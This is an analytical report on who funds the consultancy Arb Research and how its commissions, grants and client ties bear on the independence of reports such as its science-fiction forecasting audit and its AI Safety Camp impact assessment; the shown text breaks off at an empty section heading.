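# Who pays for Arb Research: clients, commissions and grants, 2021 to 2026

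## What Arb Research is and how its funding can be traced

Arb Research is a small consultancy that does commissioned research, mostly on artificial intelligence, forecasting and public policy. Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech founded it in 2021, according to *Arb*, an entry on the EA Forum. Leech was a doctoral student in AI at the University of Bristol at the time. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Leech's account made the last edit to the entry, so the date comes from the firm itself. Leech's *Academic CV* gives examples of clients' questions, including where best to run a vaccine trial, how elite education helps students, and whether Isaac Asimov was any good at predicting the future.

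Arb's most informative account of its size is a short review of 2025, which survives in a March 2026 copy in *Arb Research Work Portfolio* on Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety and neighbouring causes. Arb counted 37 projects that year and the equivalent of 4.8 full-time staff, or between six and seven person-weeks per project. It credited 27 people by first name, so most of them presumably worked part-time or on single projects. The global health team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also takes commissions, works on a similar scale. According to Rethink Priorities' *Our research process*, the team's average project takes 60% of two researchers' time for five weeks, or six person-weeks. Arb also wrote that most of its work in 2025 was "again private", so the public reports it is known for are a minority of its work and may not be representative.

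### Commissions, grants and unpaid work

Money reaches Arb's projects in three ways, and each puts pressure on the work at a different point.

A commission is work that a client requests and pays for. The client usually picks the question because it has a decision to make. It can also influence the findings without ordering changes, since it may supply the data, define success and comment on the draft, and the consultancy wants to be hired again. The larger effect may be on which reports are published. If clients can keep reports private and are more willing to release flattering ones, the published reports will look more positive than the full set, even if every report is honest.

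A grant is money given to support a project or an organisation, not to buy the funder a product. For example, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommended $5,000 to update a survey that Arb had already produced once (*Arb Research — Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*), so the question predated the grant. Grantmakers still influence which questions get answered, because they choose among proposals, and a firm that expects to apply again has a reason to be less critical of the funder and its favourite projects. There is less risk that the work goes unpublished, because a public report is often the whole point of the grant. A grant for general costs such as hiring does not bear on any particular finding, but it makes the firm more dependent on the funder.

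Arb also does pro bono or self-funded work, which has no paying client. In February 2026 it posted a paper on whether language models score well on tests partly because their training data contained near-copies of the test questions. Longterm Wiki's copy of Arb's work page lists the client as "Pro bono", but Arb names no beneficiary, and the paper looks like the firm's own research. Nobody outside the firm could have vetoed it. Most likely, either Arb funded the work from earlier fees or grants, or the authors did it in their own time. A consultancy also gains from publishing striking results, because it can use them to advertise to future clients.

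Arb described this mixture early on. In *Who's hiring?* (2022), a recruitment thread on the EA Forum, it told applicants that "Consulting is reactive, but we have lots of ideas of our own" and that they could help shape those ideas. It added, "We only take work we think is important." Together, the statements imply that Arb answers a question if a client will pay for it and Arb thinks it matters. Outsiders can't tell how selective Arb is, because it has not published a list of jobs it turned down.

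From its forum account, Arb proposed evaluating large foundations. It reasoned that megadonors deserve even more scrutiny than the charities they support, and that an evaluator who persuades a couple of people inside a foundation can redirect enormous sums. It also suggested using language models to check whether cited articles support the claims attached to them. Arb was therefore interested from the start in auditing other people's claims, including those of people with money. It would still need a client for each audit, and the obvious client for an evaluation of a foundation is the foundation itself.

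### What the public records contain

Company accounts would settle much of this, but little is available so far. CorpSignals' *Arb Research Ltd* (2026) lists a London company of that name, incorporated on 6 March 2026, with no reported turnover or staff numbers. The entry does not name the directors, so it is unclear whether this is the same firm. Even if it is, it was incorporated too late for its accounts to cover most of the period since 2021.

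The remaining evidence is a set of notices that people wrote for other purposes. The first is the client list on Arb's home page, which Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research* preserves as it stood in March 2026. Arb introduces the eight organisations with the words "Our clients include", so it doesn't claim that the list is complete, and it gives no dates, sums or projects. The list is good evidence that some working relationship existed, but not of what kind. It includes Coefficient Giving, although all the payments on public record from Coefficient Giving to Arb are grants. Arb may also have done commissioned work for the funder, or it may use "client" loosely for anyone who pays. Leech's CV slightly supports the first reading, since he lists Open Philanthropy among the clients whose questions Arb has answered.

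The client credits on Arb's work page are more useful, because they link a payer to a particular piece of work. Each entry lists a title, a date, the authors and the client. Where the client line names an organisation, a reader can be fairly confident that the work was for that organisation. The credit doesn't show how much the client paid, whether it saw a draft or whether it had to approve the release. Some credits don't identify a client. For example, the 2025 review, which covers the whole year's work, lists the client as "Misc". Private projects may never be listed.

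Funders' databases give grant amounts, which Arb's pages do not. They list three grants from Open Philanthropy to Arb, totalling $100,000. The copies of these records in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — Staff Support* and *Arb Research — AI Governance Retreat* date the earliest grant to February 2023 and the latest to April 2025. Longterm Wiki's profile of the firm, *Arb Research*, states that the exact amounts are not public, but the site's own grant records contradict this. Divided among 4.8 full-time posts, $100,000 comes to less than $21,000 per post for a single year, and $70,000 of it was for a retreat, so these grants cannot have sustained the firm. With 37 projects in a year, fees are the most likely source of the rest, although other funders' grants may have covered part of it. It is fairly safe to infer that Arb depends mostly on income from one project to the next.

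Grants to people instead of firms can also be hard to find in databases. Leech's CV lists a 2022 early-career award from Open Philanthropy and a 2021 grant for "general career support" from Emergent Ventures, a programme at the Mercatus Center. Since 2023, Open Philanthropy has left individuals' names off most pages about personal grants, and it has edited some older pages to remove them, according to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*. A search of its database for an Arb founder may therefore find nothing even where a grant exists.

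### Why a commission may leave no trace in a grant database

The most serious gap concerns contracts. Open Philanthropy once published a page about a $121,124 contract with Hypermind, a forecasting company, to work with the forecasting platform Metaculus on a tournament about AI development, covering trends in hardware, benchmark performance, research and economic impact. It is the sort of job Arb might do. At the foot of the page, Open Philanthropy notes that it used a contractor agreement and that "we typically do not publish pages for contractor agreements", though it occasionally chooses to.

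Open Philanthropy attached the same sentence to a contract of about $22,400 with Big Picture, a government affairs consultancy in Japan, and its general account of its publishing process sets out the rule. The funder publishes almost all grants. It withholds some for safety, for instance where a government has a history of targeting people who run charities, and others for privacy or because publicity would help political opponents. It sometimes publishes contracts with a "grant-like" purpose, such as producing research on a priority topic, but does not publish other contracts. The funder kept this policy after changing its name to Coefficient Giving. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it promises to publish the "vast majority" of grants but writes only that it "may" publish information about contracts.

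Arb's work could fall on either side of that line. A publicly available survey of AI safety research is close to the funder's own example of a grant-like purpose. A memo to help a programme officer decide on an application looks much more like an ordinary purchase of services, and would probably get no page. Arb says most of its work is private, so the second type may well be common.

The database includes some contracts, and size doesn't seem to determine which ones. One is the small contract with Big Picture. Another, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Swift Centre — Alternative Protein Forecasting*, was $116,707 for a forecasting project on alternative proteins. Open Philanthropy called it an "experimental contract", meaning one with less vetting than usual. A published contract is solid evidence of a commission, but a search for Arb that returns three grants and no contracts is hardly evidence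 that Open Philanthropy never hired the firm. We would expect the same result if it had hired Arb a dozen times. The $100,000 is therefore a minimum for what Open Philanthropy paid Arb, not an estimate of the total.

Even this partial check is unavailable for several others on Arb's client list. A company such as Stripe has no particular reason to disclose what it pays a contractor.

### Disclosures by the authors

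Notes inside the reports can fill gaps in the databases, since the authors know who hired them. For example, Holton and Yagudin begin their assessment of AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for newcomers to the field, by stating that the camp's organisers commissioned it. They later added a conflict-of-interest statement. Such notes are the best source on how a particular report came about, but they exist only for published reports whose authors thought to include them.

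Gavin Leech also discloses his own ties. His forum profile lists six "Conflicts of interest", including Open Philanthropy, Emergent Ventures and the Infrastructure Fund, another funder in effective altruism. He does not explain there what each tie involves or when it began. His CV gives some of the detail. He reviewed applications for AI Safety Camp from 2018 to 2022, and in 2022 and 2023 he advised the Mercatus Center, which is also on Arb's client list. He is also a "regrantor" on the funding site Manifund, which means he distributes other donors' money at his own discretion. Such ties are not unusual in a small field where the same people review, fund and employ one another, and Leech discloses more than he had to. But his list covers only one founder and does not replace a statement by the firm about a given project.

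Arb appears to have no published policy on conflicts of interest or on whether a client may delay, edit or suppress a report. Its home page mentions neither, and web searches found nothing elsewhere. Individual contracts may well cover both. Others in the same field have published at least part of their rules. Rethink Priorities says that it shows clients a commissioned report late in the process, as a near-final draft. Under Coefficient Giving's written policy, staff who investigate grants must tell their manager about a conflict at the outset and should refuse gifts from grantees and contractors where possible. Arb has the equivalent of five full-time staff and may never have got round to writing a policy. Without a published one, outsiders have to judge each report by what its authors chose to disclose.

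### Four questions about independence

It helps to ask four separate questions about the independence of Arb's work, because the answers can differ for the same report.

1. Who chose the question? A client who picks it can keep an awkward subject off the table without interfering in anything that follows. Client credits help here, although a credit does not rule out that Arb suggested the project.
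2. Who controlled the method? This covers the choice of data and of what to measure, and also who could ask for changes to a draft. Only notes inside a report are likely to answer it.
3. Who could stop publication? For a private report the answer is probably the client. For a published one it is usually unknown, since the fact that a client allowed a report to appear does not tell us whether the client could have blocked it.
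4. What ties did the authors have to the subject? Friendship, past employment or an old grant can matter as much as a fee, and they can be present when no client is paying at all.

A commissioned report can do well on the second question and badly on the first. A self-funded report has no client, but it can still be about its authors' friends.

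## The first commissions: forecasting records and talent searches, 2021 to 2022

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked Arb to check how often three science-fiction writers had been right about the future. Karnofsky had been arguing on his blog that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. His argument depends on forecasts decades ahead, and a common objection is that people are bad at making them. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at prediction, and warned against picking only those who became famous by getting big things right. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he and a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, had looked hard for systematic answers and found few, mostly because old predictions are difficult to judge.

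Karnofsky therefore had a stake in the result. A terrible record would have helped his critics, though a good one would not have shown that he was right about AI.

### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted people who had made reasonably thoughtful predictions about things somewhat like advances in AI, and who were not famous for being right. He vaguely remembered the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction, googled it and took the names that came up, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had glanced at a couple of articles about their predictions beforehand to check whether they were relevant. He also wrote that he had not tried the exercise on anyone else and discarded the results.

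Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. It searched the files with pattern-matching and by hand, then worked with contractors to score the hundreds of predictions it found. A prediction earned two points if it was unambiguously right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was unambiguously wrong. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). They separated claims about what technology could do from claims about its effects on the economy or culture, and dropped predictions unrelated to technology.

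Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb usually assigned these the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions, so a prediction could be marked wrong for not coming true by a date the writer had never given.

Karnofsky reported only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The hit rates below leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Technology only | Difficult only |
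|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

Asimov's 73% comes from only 15 predictions, so it isn't very reliable. Karnofsky was still most impressed by Asimov, who in 1964 expected that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Clarke's record was solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's was bad.

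He judged the record "fine" overall, but acknowledged that there was no clear benchmark, since a 50% hit rate is impressive on hard questions and worthless on coin flips. He also thought that current forecasts about AI deserved more trust than the writers' casual remarks, because the forecasters had surveyed experts, weighed counterarguments and practised attaching probabilities to their beliefs. He argued that the "most important century" idea would deserve to be taken seriously even if AI forecasts were only as good as Asimov's or Heinlein's. Some readers weren't convinced that the comparison could support this conclusion, since the claim that AI will take over scientific research is much bigger than most of those Arb scored.

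### Who paid, and who decided what

Karnofsky does not say who paid for the work. His only disclosure is a footnote giving his job at Open Philanthropy. Jonny Spicer of Sage, which builds forecasting tools, later tried to automate the scoring. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, his write-up, says that Karnofsky "commissioned" the report but does not mention a fee or its source. Spicer estimates that the project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. A new firm probably wouldn't do that much work unpaid at someone else's request. Open Philanthropy is the most likely funder because it had funded a related Arb review a few months earlier, but Karnofsky could also have paid personally. Open Philanthropy's grant database can't settle the question because it usually omits contractor agreements.

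Karnofsky chose both the question and the writers. He picked the writers from a search result, which protected against deliberate cherry-picking but less well against accidental bias. One reader suggested that science-fiction writers whose imagined futures come to look silly may not stay in anyone's "Big Three". If so, fame partly depends on accuracy, though Karnofsky treated the two as unrelated.

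Control of the method was more divided. Karnofsky chose which figures to present and decided not to ask how confident the writers had been, which spared them a test that many forecasters fail. Arb did the scoring, and there is some evidence, though limited, that it didn't simply defer to Karnofsky, who had asked for the work. He writes that he did not always agree with the scores. For example, he admired one of Clarke's predictions, that satellites would let people do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. After Karnofsky had drafted his post, Arb lowered the prediction's difficulty rating from 4 to 3, which removed it from the strictest category. Karnofsky disagreed in a footnote but kept the new rating.

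Nobody has said whether Karnofsky could have blocked publication. Arb released a full report, so readers did not have to rely on his summary. The word "fine" is his. His organisation was already a source of money for Arb and its founders, but his post does not mention that the organisation had funded the earlier review or that it gave Gavin Leech an early-career award the same year.

### Corrections and critics

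Arb published the scored predictions and the code for the summary statistics. It offered $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed in response to a criticism, and promised to log the criticisms it rejected as well. These were good safeguards, and unusual for a small consultancy. But the payment is best suited to catching individual errors, because it is too small to reward someone for rescoring the whole set under stricter rules.

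Arb changed some of its gradings after readers sent in corrections. It had marked as correct Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. A reader thought the prediction was plainly wrong, and Arb downgraded it to ambiguous. Arb also stopped counting an Asimov prediction of space cities within ten years after another reader questioned the date. These changes worsened Heinlein's record and improved Asimov's, so Arb was willing to revise its results in either direction.

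Other disputes remained unresolved. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, cash on delivery. Arb took this as a promise of cheap commercial flights and marked it wrong, but a reader thought it meant the technology would be ready once somebody paid for it. Arb's data collector conceded that most of the entries were nothing like the precisely worded questions modern forecasters answer.

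The most thorough criticism, by the technology blogger Dan Luu, is also mainly about vagueness. Luu scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that none of those with enough clear predictions got more than about 10% right. Ray Kurzweil, the best known of them, got 7%. Luu and Karnofsky were mostly grading different people by different standards, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. Luu accepted that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would beat the futurists even under stricter marking.

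Luu's objections to the scoring are more damaging. One is that near misses should count as misses, whereas Karnofsky's hit rates exclude them. Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in the same category, so the published totals don't show how many there were of each. Counting the whole category as wrong gives a lower bound for each hit rate. Asimov falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%, which is noticeable but not enough to make a fine record hopeless.

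Luu also objected that Arb gave full marks to some statements that could hardly have turned out false, such as one that computers "may well" be used to foster creativity. This problem is harder to fix by recalculating the hit rate. Success on such predictions doesn't do much to show that precise forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability are reliable, which is the kind of forecasting Karnofsky wanted to defend. The audit is decent evidence that these writers had sensible ideas about the future, but much weaker evidence that anyone can put dates and probabilities on it.

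Luu thanked both of Arb's founders for comments or corrections and gave Arb credit for checking its raters' answers and offering the bounty. Neither Arb nor Karnofsky seems to have published a reply.

Spicer used a language model to automate Arb's scoring and reports the same score as Arb for just over 60% of predictions. The test covered a single newspaper article by Asimov, in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The model's list matched ten of them, and seven of those ten received identical scores in the run that Spicer presents. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, because they were generally harsher. This agreement shows that a model can imitate Arb's standards, which is useful for auditing more people cheaply, but it isn't independent evidence of whether those standards were too generous.

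### Forecasters against experts

The related review that Open Philanthropy funded, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), came out in March 2022, some months before the audit. It examined whether skilled amateurs predict events better than specialists do. The belief that they do was popular in effective altruism, largely because of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Each year the project called its top 2% of participants "superforecasters".

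The review ends with the words "Research funded by Open Philanthropy". The authors estimate that the work took 2.1 person-weeks, and say they were given an initial set of studies to branch out from and general advice on how to search. That sounds like a commission, although "funded" could also describe a grant. Either way, the payment predates all three of Open Philanthropy's recorded grants to Arb, so the $100,000 total for those grants understates what it has paid Arb.

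Arb was nearly certain that forecasters beat the general public (99%) and simple statistical models (95%). It was much less sure that they beat experts. It found surprisingly few studies that compared the two, and many were poorly done or hard to check. The best one found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, then unpublished, had compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

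The review's most contentious finding concerned a claim that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified information. Arb traced this claim to an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. The researchers combined the forecasters' predictions using an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100%. They had picked this algorithm after the fact from about twenty. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where participants trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. When Good Judgment's forecasters used a market too, they did about as well as the analysts. Much of the famous advantage may have come from how the researchers combined the forecasts.

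Arb also made a mistake when it initially described the winning side as superforecasters. A commenter pointed out that the algorithm had pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. Misha Yagudin disputed this at first, partly because Good Judgment's researchers had described the study in the same way. Arb then emailed the company that grew out of the project, changed the wording and recorded the change in a footnote. A week after the review appeared, Yagudin reported that the company had confirmed the commenter's account.

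Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then published a response admitting that imprecise language on their website had added to the confusion, and that they had no data directly comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market. They stood by the claim that Good Judgment's best methods had been 34.7% more accurate over 139 questions. They also argued indirectly that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts even without the algorithm for combining forecasts. In the following year, superforecasters trading in their own market had done about as well as the algorithm, with no statistically significant difference, and the argument assumes the same was true the year before. This is a reasonable reply to Arb, but it relies on results from two different years. The company also sells superforecasting, so it had a larger stake in the answer than Open Philanthropy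 did.

Muehlhauser, who worked at the funder, Open Philanthropy, commented on the review, though the authors noted that commenters did not necessarily endorse it. The review's sceptical findings went against the authors' own interests, which makes them more credible than enthusiastic ones would have been. Yagudin is a successful competitive forecaster, and the authors mention that a team including him had far outscored a rival team of "top forecasters" in one tournament.

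A year later, Leech and Yagudin reached conclusions more favourable to forecasters in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a follow-up for the Institute for Progress. Leech describes it on his website as an elaboration of the earlier work. They repeated the criticism of the 30% claim and reported that a fair comparison gave the amateurs a 10% advantage, which was not statistically significant. But they saw good reason to suspect that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probabilities. They advised policymakers to consider spending part of their planning budgets on top outside forecasters, because "it could pay off enormously".

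Yagudin co-leads Samotsvety, a forecasting group that could benefit from such contracts. The biographical note under the article mentions his role, but the authors don't discuss it as a conflict of interest. They name no funder for the follow-up. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, may have paid them for it, or they may have written it to publicise research that Open Philanthropy had already bought.

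### Talent searches and "Ten Hard Problems"

Much less is public about Arb's early talent searches. In its 2022 recruitment post, Arb wrote that it was working with Emergent Ventures and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, "on their AI talent programme". Arb did not describe its role or say which of the two paid, if either did. The work looks like a commission, since the programme belonged to the other organisations and Arb was looking for more work at the time. Leech had already received a grant from Emergent Ventures in 2021.

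*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of AI research, also has a Schmidt connection. It reviews a list of problems drawn up by AI2050, a five-year, $125 million programme that the Schmidts fund. The problems range from making AI systems reliable to handling their effects on jobs and geopolitics. According to AI2050's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, the list draws on research and other initiatives that involved the programme's co-chairs, Eric Schmidt and James Manyika. Four of the paper's five authors worked at Arb and analysed the individual problems. The fifth, Simson Garfinkel of the company BasisTech, wrote the introduction and conclusion and edited the rest.

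The paper quite likely began as a Schmidt commission. It lists "Schmidt Futures" among its keywords, is organised around AI2050's list and guiding question, and has headings worded as if the programme had succeeded by 2050. It covers research up to January 2023, so most of the work probably followed soon after Arb's talent work for the same organisation. The paper appeared in February 2024, and the gap would make sense if a client had received a private version first. But academic papers are often late for other reasons, and researchers can review a funder's list without being paid by the funder, so a commission is only a plausible inference.

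If Schmidt Futures did pay, the main limit on the paper's independence was the choice of subject. The authors start from the ten problems and turn each into a research agenda. That is useful to a programme that has already chosen its priorities, but it doesn't evaluate whether they were the right ones.

### A proposal to evaluate foundations

In 2022, Arb posted a proposal for scrutinising megadonors. It gave the example of the Global Fund, which spends about $4 billion a year on fighting disease. Arb had seen claims that the fund's work was twice as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people through the charity GiveDirectly, but fell short of the standard that the evaluator GiveWell sets for its top charities. Arb wanted someone to check such claims properly. It also suggested that big, cautious foundations can waste money or do harm, and cited the Gates Foundation's support for a health-statistics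 institute as an arguable case.

Arb made the proposal partly to learn how often conservative giving fails, for comparison with "hits-based" giving, in which a donor accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. The proposal could have produced evidence that Open Philanthropy, a prominent advocate of hits-based giving, would welcome. Both of Arb's examples were funders outside effective altruism. Arb's reasoning did not exempt Open Philanthropy from the same scrutiny, but Arb did not suggest starting there.

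There is no public sign that anyone funded the idea, and none of Open Philanthropy's three recorded grants to Arb was for it. A foundation could have hired Arb to evaluate it privately, but then the donors and charities that might have learned from the result would never have seen it.

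## The AI Safety Camp assessment and the dispute over paid evaluation, 2023 to 2024

By the end of 2023 the organisers of AI Safety Camp were working as volunteers. Some of the camp's money had come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the organisers had frozen $255,000 in case they had to return it. In January 2024 Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they would not run a tenth camp without new funding. Five donors had offered $7,000 on Manifund, but the offers would lapse unless the total reached $28,000. To support their appeal, the organisers cited a preliminary result from an assessment they had commissioned from Arb, which put the camp's cost per new AI safety researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000.

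Arb had posted the assessment, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), only the day before. Linsefors said that the organisers had never had the staff time for a proper follow-up study and largely wanted to test their own belief in the camp. They also hoped the results would help them decide whether to bring back in-person camps. The timing makes the assessment look like a fundraising document, but that is compatible with these motives, since people who believe in their programme will expect an honest evaluation to help them raise money.

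A reader asked what the assessment had cost. Sam Holton, its lead author, declined to quote a price for similar work, but Ellen answered that the organisers had paid Arb $10,000, using "separate funding we were able to source". That was more than a third of what they needed to save the camp's offers on Manifund. Ellen did not say who provided the $10,000. It could have been a sympathetic donor, or a sceptical funder who wanted evidence before making a grant.

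The price seems low. If the work took as long as Arb's average project in 2025, Arb earned about $1,500 per person-week. It may have given the camp a discount or spent less time on the job.

### How Arb counted new researchers

Arb measured the camp by the number of people who became AI safety researchers and would not have done so otherwise. Borrowing from models of economic growth, it reasoned that a field's output depends on how many researchers it has, how hard and how productively they work, and how well they are matched to projects, and that only the number of researchers can grow without limit. Arb also doubted that such a short programme could change anyone's working habits for long. It did not try to judge the quality of the alumni's research because it thought this was too difficult.

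Arb looked up the careers of 101 people from camps 4 to 6, which were all online and long enough ago for results to show. Of these, 21 had no relevant publications before the camp but at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project and its follow-ups. Arb then excluded people with previous research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career towards AI safety after attending.

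The headline result depends on those eight people, and outsiders can't check most of them. Arb names only two, Fabien Roger of Redwood Research and Alex Mallen of EleutherAI, whereas it had published every score in its science-fiction audit. The assessment also has no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend, and Arb acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested in the field. On the other hand, counting publications misses alumni who do useful work without publishing.

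Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies, from about a tenth of participants. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. (Elsewhere, Arb's report puts the number of pivotal cases at five.) People with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys, so Arb also gave a very cautious figure of 1.6% (4 out of 249), which assumes the camp converted nobody who didn't reply.

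Holton's own estimate was 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence, which is a narrow range to base on eight cases. If the 101 people were a random sample of future participants, chance alone would give a 70% interval of about 5 to 11%. That calculation is not Arb's, but it suggests that Holton made almost no allowance for misjudged careers or for changes in the camp.

Jan Kulveit commented on the assessment that he thought the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated as one thing. Holton replied that he shared the concern and therefore trusted the tracking of camps 4 to 6 more than the survey. Gavin Leech added that the report could have emphasised more that its results might generalise poorly.

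### What a new researcher costs

Arb took the organisers' proposed budgets, which ran from $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and assumed 100 participants.

| Share who become researchers | New researchers a year | Cost of each at $60,000 | Cost of each at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | 5 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% (4 of 249) | 1.6 | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The first two rows are Arb's. The third is a new calculation that applies the same method to Arb's most cautious rate.

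The headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 combines the low rate with the small budget and the high rate with the large one. Arb doesn't explain this choice, though it makes sense if a better-funded camp converts more people. Arb's summary and the organisers' appeal both left out the extremes, so someone who read only the appeal would not have known the full range went up to $60,000. Ellen's Manifund page gives the actual cost of the tenth camp as $189,000. If there were 100 participants and Holton's rate of 5 to 10% is right, each new researcher would have cost between $19,000 and $38,000, a bit more than the headline range.

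For comparison, Holton and Yagudin used the database of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which funds AI safety projects and researchers. Grants for people to build skills averaged $53,000 a year, and funding an AI safety researcher cost roughly $80,000 a year. They tentatively concluded that producing researchers through the camp was slightly more valuable than funding a typical AI safety project, but warned that this depends heavily on one's views about the field.

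The conclusion holds up fairly well on the small budget, where a new researcher would cost less than a year of LTFF-funded training even at 1.6%. On the large budget, the same rate makes a new researcher more than three times as expensive as the training. The 1.6% rate is almost certainly too low, because the tracking found eight plausible conversions in just three camps. But even at 5%, which is within Arb's preferred range, a new researcher costs more than the training on the large budget.

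Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, a more selective programme that pairs junior researchers with established mentors. He objected to comparing the cost of a new researcher with the cost of funding an existing one. In his view, training and mentorship limit the number of researchers more than money does, so a funder can't simply choose between the two. Kidd also thought Arb had missed a benefit of the camp. Several people credited it with helping them learn to lead research, and he thought the field's main bottleneck was a lack of good research leads. Holton agreed that the two programmes complement each other. He said Arb had generally treated effects it couldn't measure well as negligible, to keep the estimate conservative.

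### Arb's ties to the camp

The assessment did not at first mention Arb's links to the camp, and an audio copy dated 24 January 2024 includes only the note about the commission. Arb later added a conflict-of-interest statement to the EA Forum version. It says that Arb's directors, Leech and Yagudin, were alumni of the camp and had friends in its community. It describes Holton's investigation as independent, but adds that both directors and both organisers were invited to comment before publication. Arb's copy on LessWrong, another forum popular with AI safety researchers, does not include the statement.

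According to Ellen, Leech deliberately stood back and appointed Holton, who had no connections with the camp, as the main evaluator. Yagudin's role is less clear, because the statement includes him among the people invited to comment, but he is also one of the report's two authors.

The statement doesn't mention that Leech reviewed applications to the camp in the years that Arb tracked. He may therefore have helped select some of the people whose careers his firm evaluated.

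Arb's founders were also part of the evidence. Holton and Yagudin name Leech as a typical example of the researchers the camp produced, based on the survey respondents who called it pivotal. This means that a founder of Arb had answered the firm's own survey. They also quote the organisers' list of jobs and organisations that came out of the camp, which includes both founders.

This had little effect on the numbers. Leech seems to have attended in 2018, before the tracked camps, so he isn't one of the eight people counted in the headline figure. If he was one of the four pivotal cases in the survey, removing him would leave three out of 23, or 13% instead of 17%. Still, Arb could easily have left him out and avoided an obvious objection.

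### Whether a paid evaluator can criticise its client

Thomas Kwa, commenting on the organisers' appeal, thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had turned the camp down for a good reason, and asked whether anyone had written the case against it. He did not consider the assessment independent, because the camp had commissioned it. He also argued that Arb should have estimated the value of the alumni's research instead of counting people, because a few researchers have most of the impact.

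The argument continued on LessWrong, where one reader asked why it mattered who commissioned an assessment as long as the investigation was independent. Another replied that it mattered a lot, because people can very rarely bring themselves to strongly criticise in public someone who is paying them. One of the organisers pointed out that this was a one-off job and they were unlikely to pay Arb again whatever it found. The second reader thought this helped only a little, because people feel indebted to whoever has paid them, the organisers and Arb would probably deal with each other again, and Arb would go on to work with other clients.

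The point about other clients is particularly relevant to Arb because Holton was inviting similar commissions in the comments on the assessment. Prospective clients could see how the firm had treated the camp, and a harsh report might have put some of them off. Arb also had some reason to avoid being lenient, since clients who want to convince donors gain little from an evaluator known for being soft.

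Linsefors replied that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation and had not tried to influence the result, but accepted that readers had no way of knowing this. The organisers mostly left the method to Arb. The main exception was Linsefors's request for interviews with the camp's most successful alumni about how much they thought it had mattered. This is a sensible way to study a programme whose value may depend on a few people, but it directs the evaluator to the most flattering cases. Arb was supposed to present the interviews in a second report, which it does not seem to have published. Ellen called the worry about independence valid and thought it was enough reason to take the assessment "with a grain of salt".

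Some signs suggest that Holton was not just trying to please the client. He wrote that he had expected to find almost no real career changes, and he published the pessimistic estimate of $60,000. He also accepted corrections that made the camp look worse. In reply to a comment, he had estimated that $1 million spent on the camp would buy 333 quality-adjusted years of research. Joel Becker objected that this ignored the lower value the underlying model gives to engineers and to work done years from now. Within half an hour, Holton cut the figure to about 75 and added that it should probably be lower still.

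Making concessions like these is much easier than publishing a report that could close the client's programme. Arb never had to decide whether to publish such a report, because the results were good. Linsefors said she would not have wanted Arb to hide bad findings, but neither side has said whether the organisers could have stopped publication.

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research, agreed with Kwa that an independently commissioned report would be better evidence, but asked who would have commissioned one. He was hardly neutral, since he had recently given the camp €5,000 and Arb had named him as probably the most impactful of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. But his question was fair, because few people other than the organisers had both a reason to want such a report and the money to pay for it.

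Linsefors mentioned two evaluations that the camp had not commissioned. One was a survey about resources for learning AI alignment. The other was *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022) by Charlie Steiner, an independent researcher who had interviewed a sample of participants and mentors. One interested person can manage a set of interviews, but looking up 101 careers is much more work, and it's harder to find someone who will do it unpaid.

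### Why the LTFF gave past results less weight

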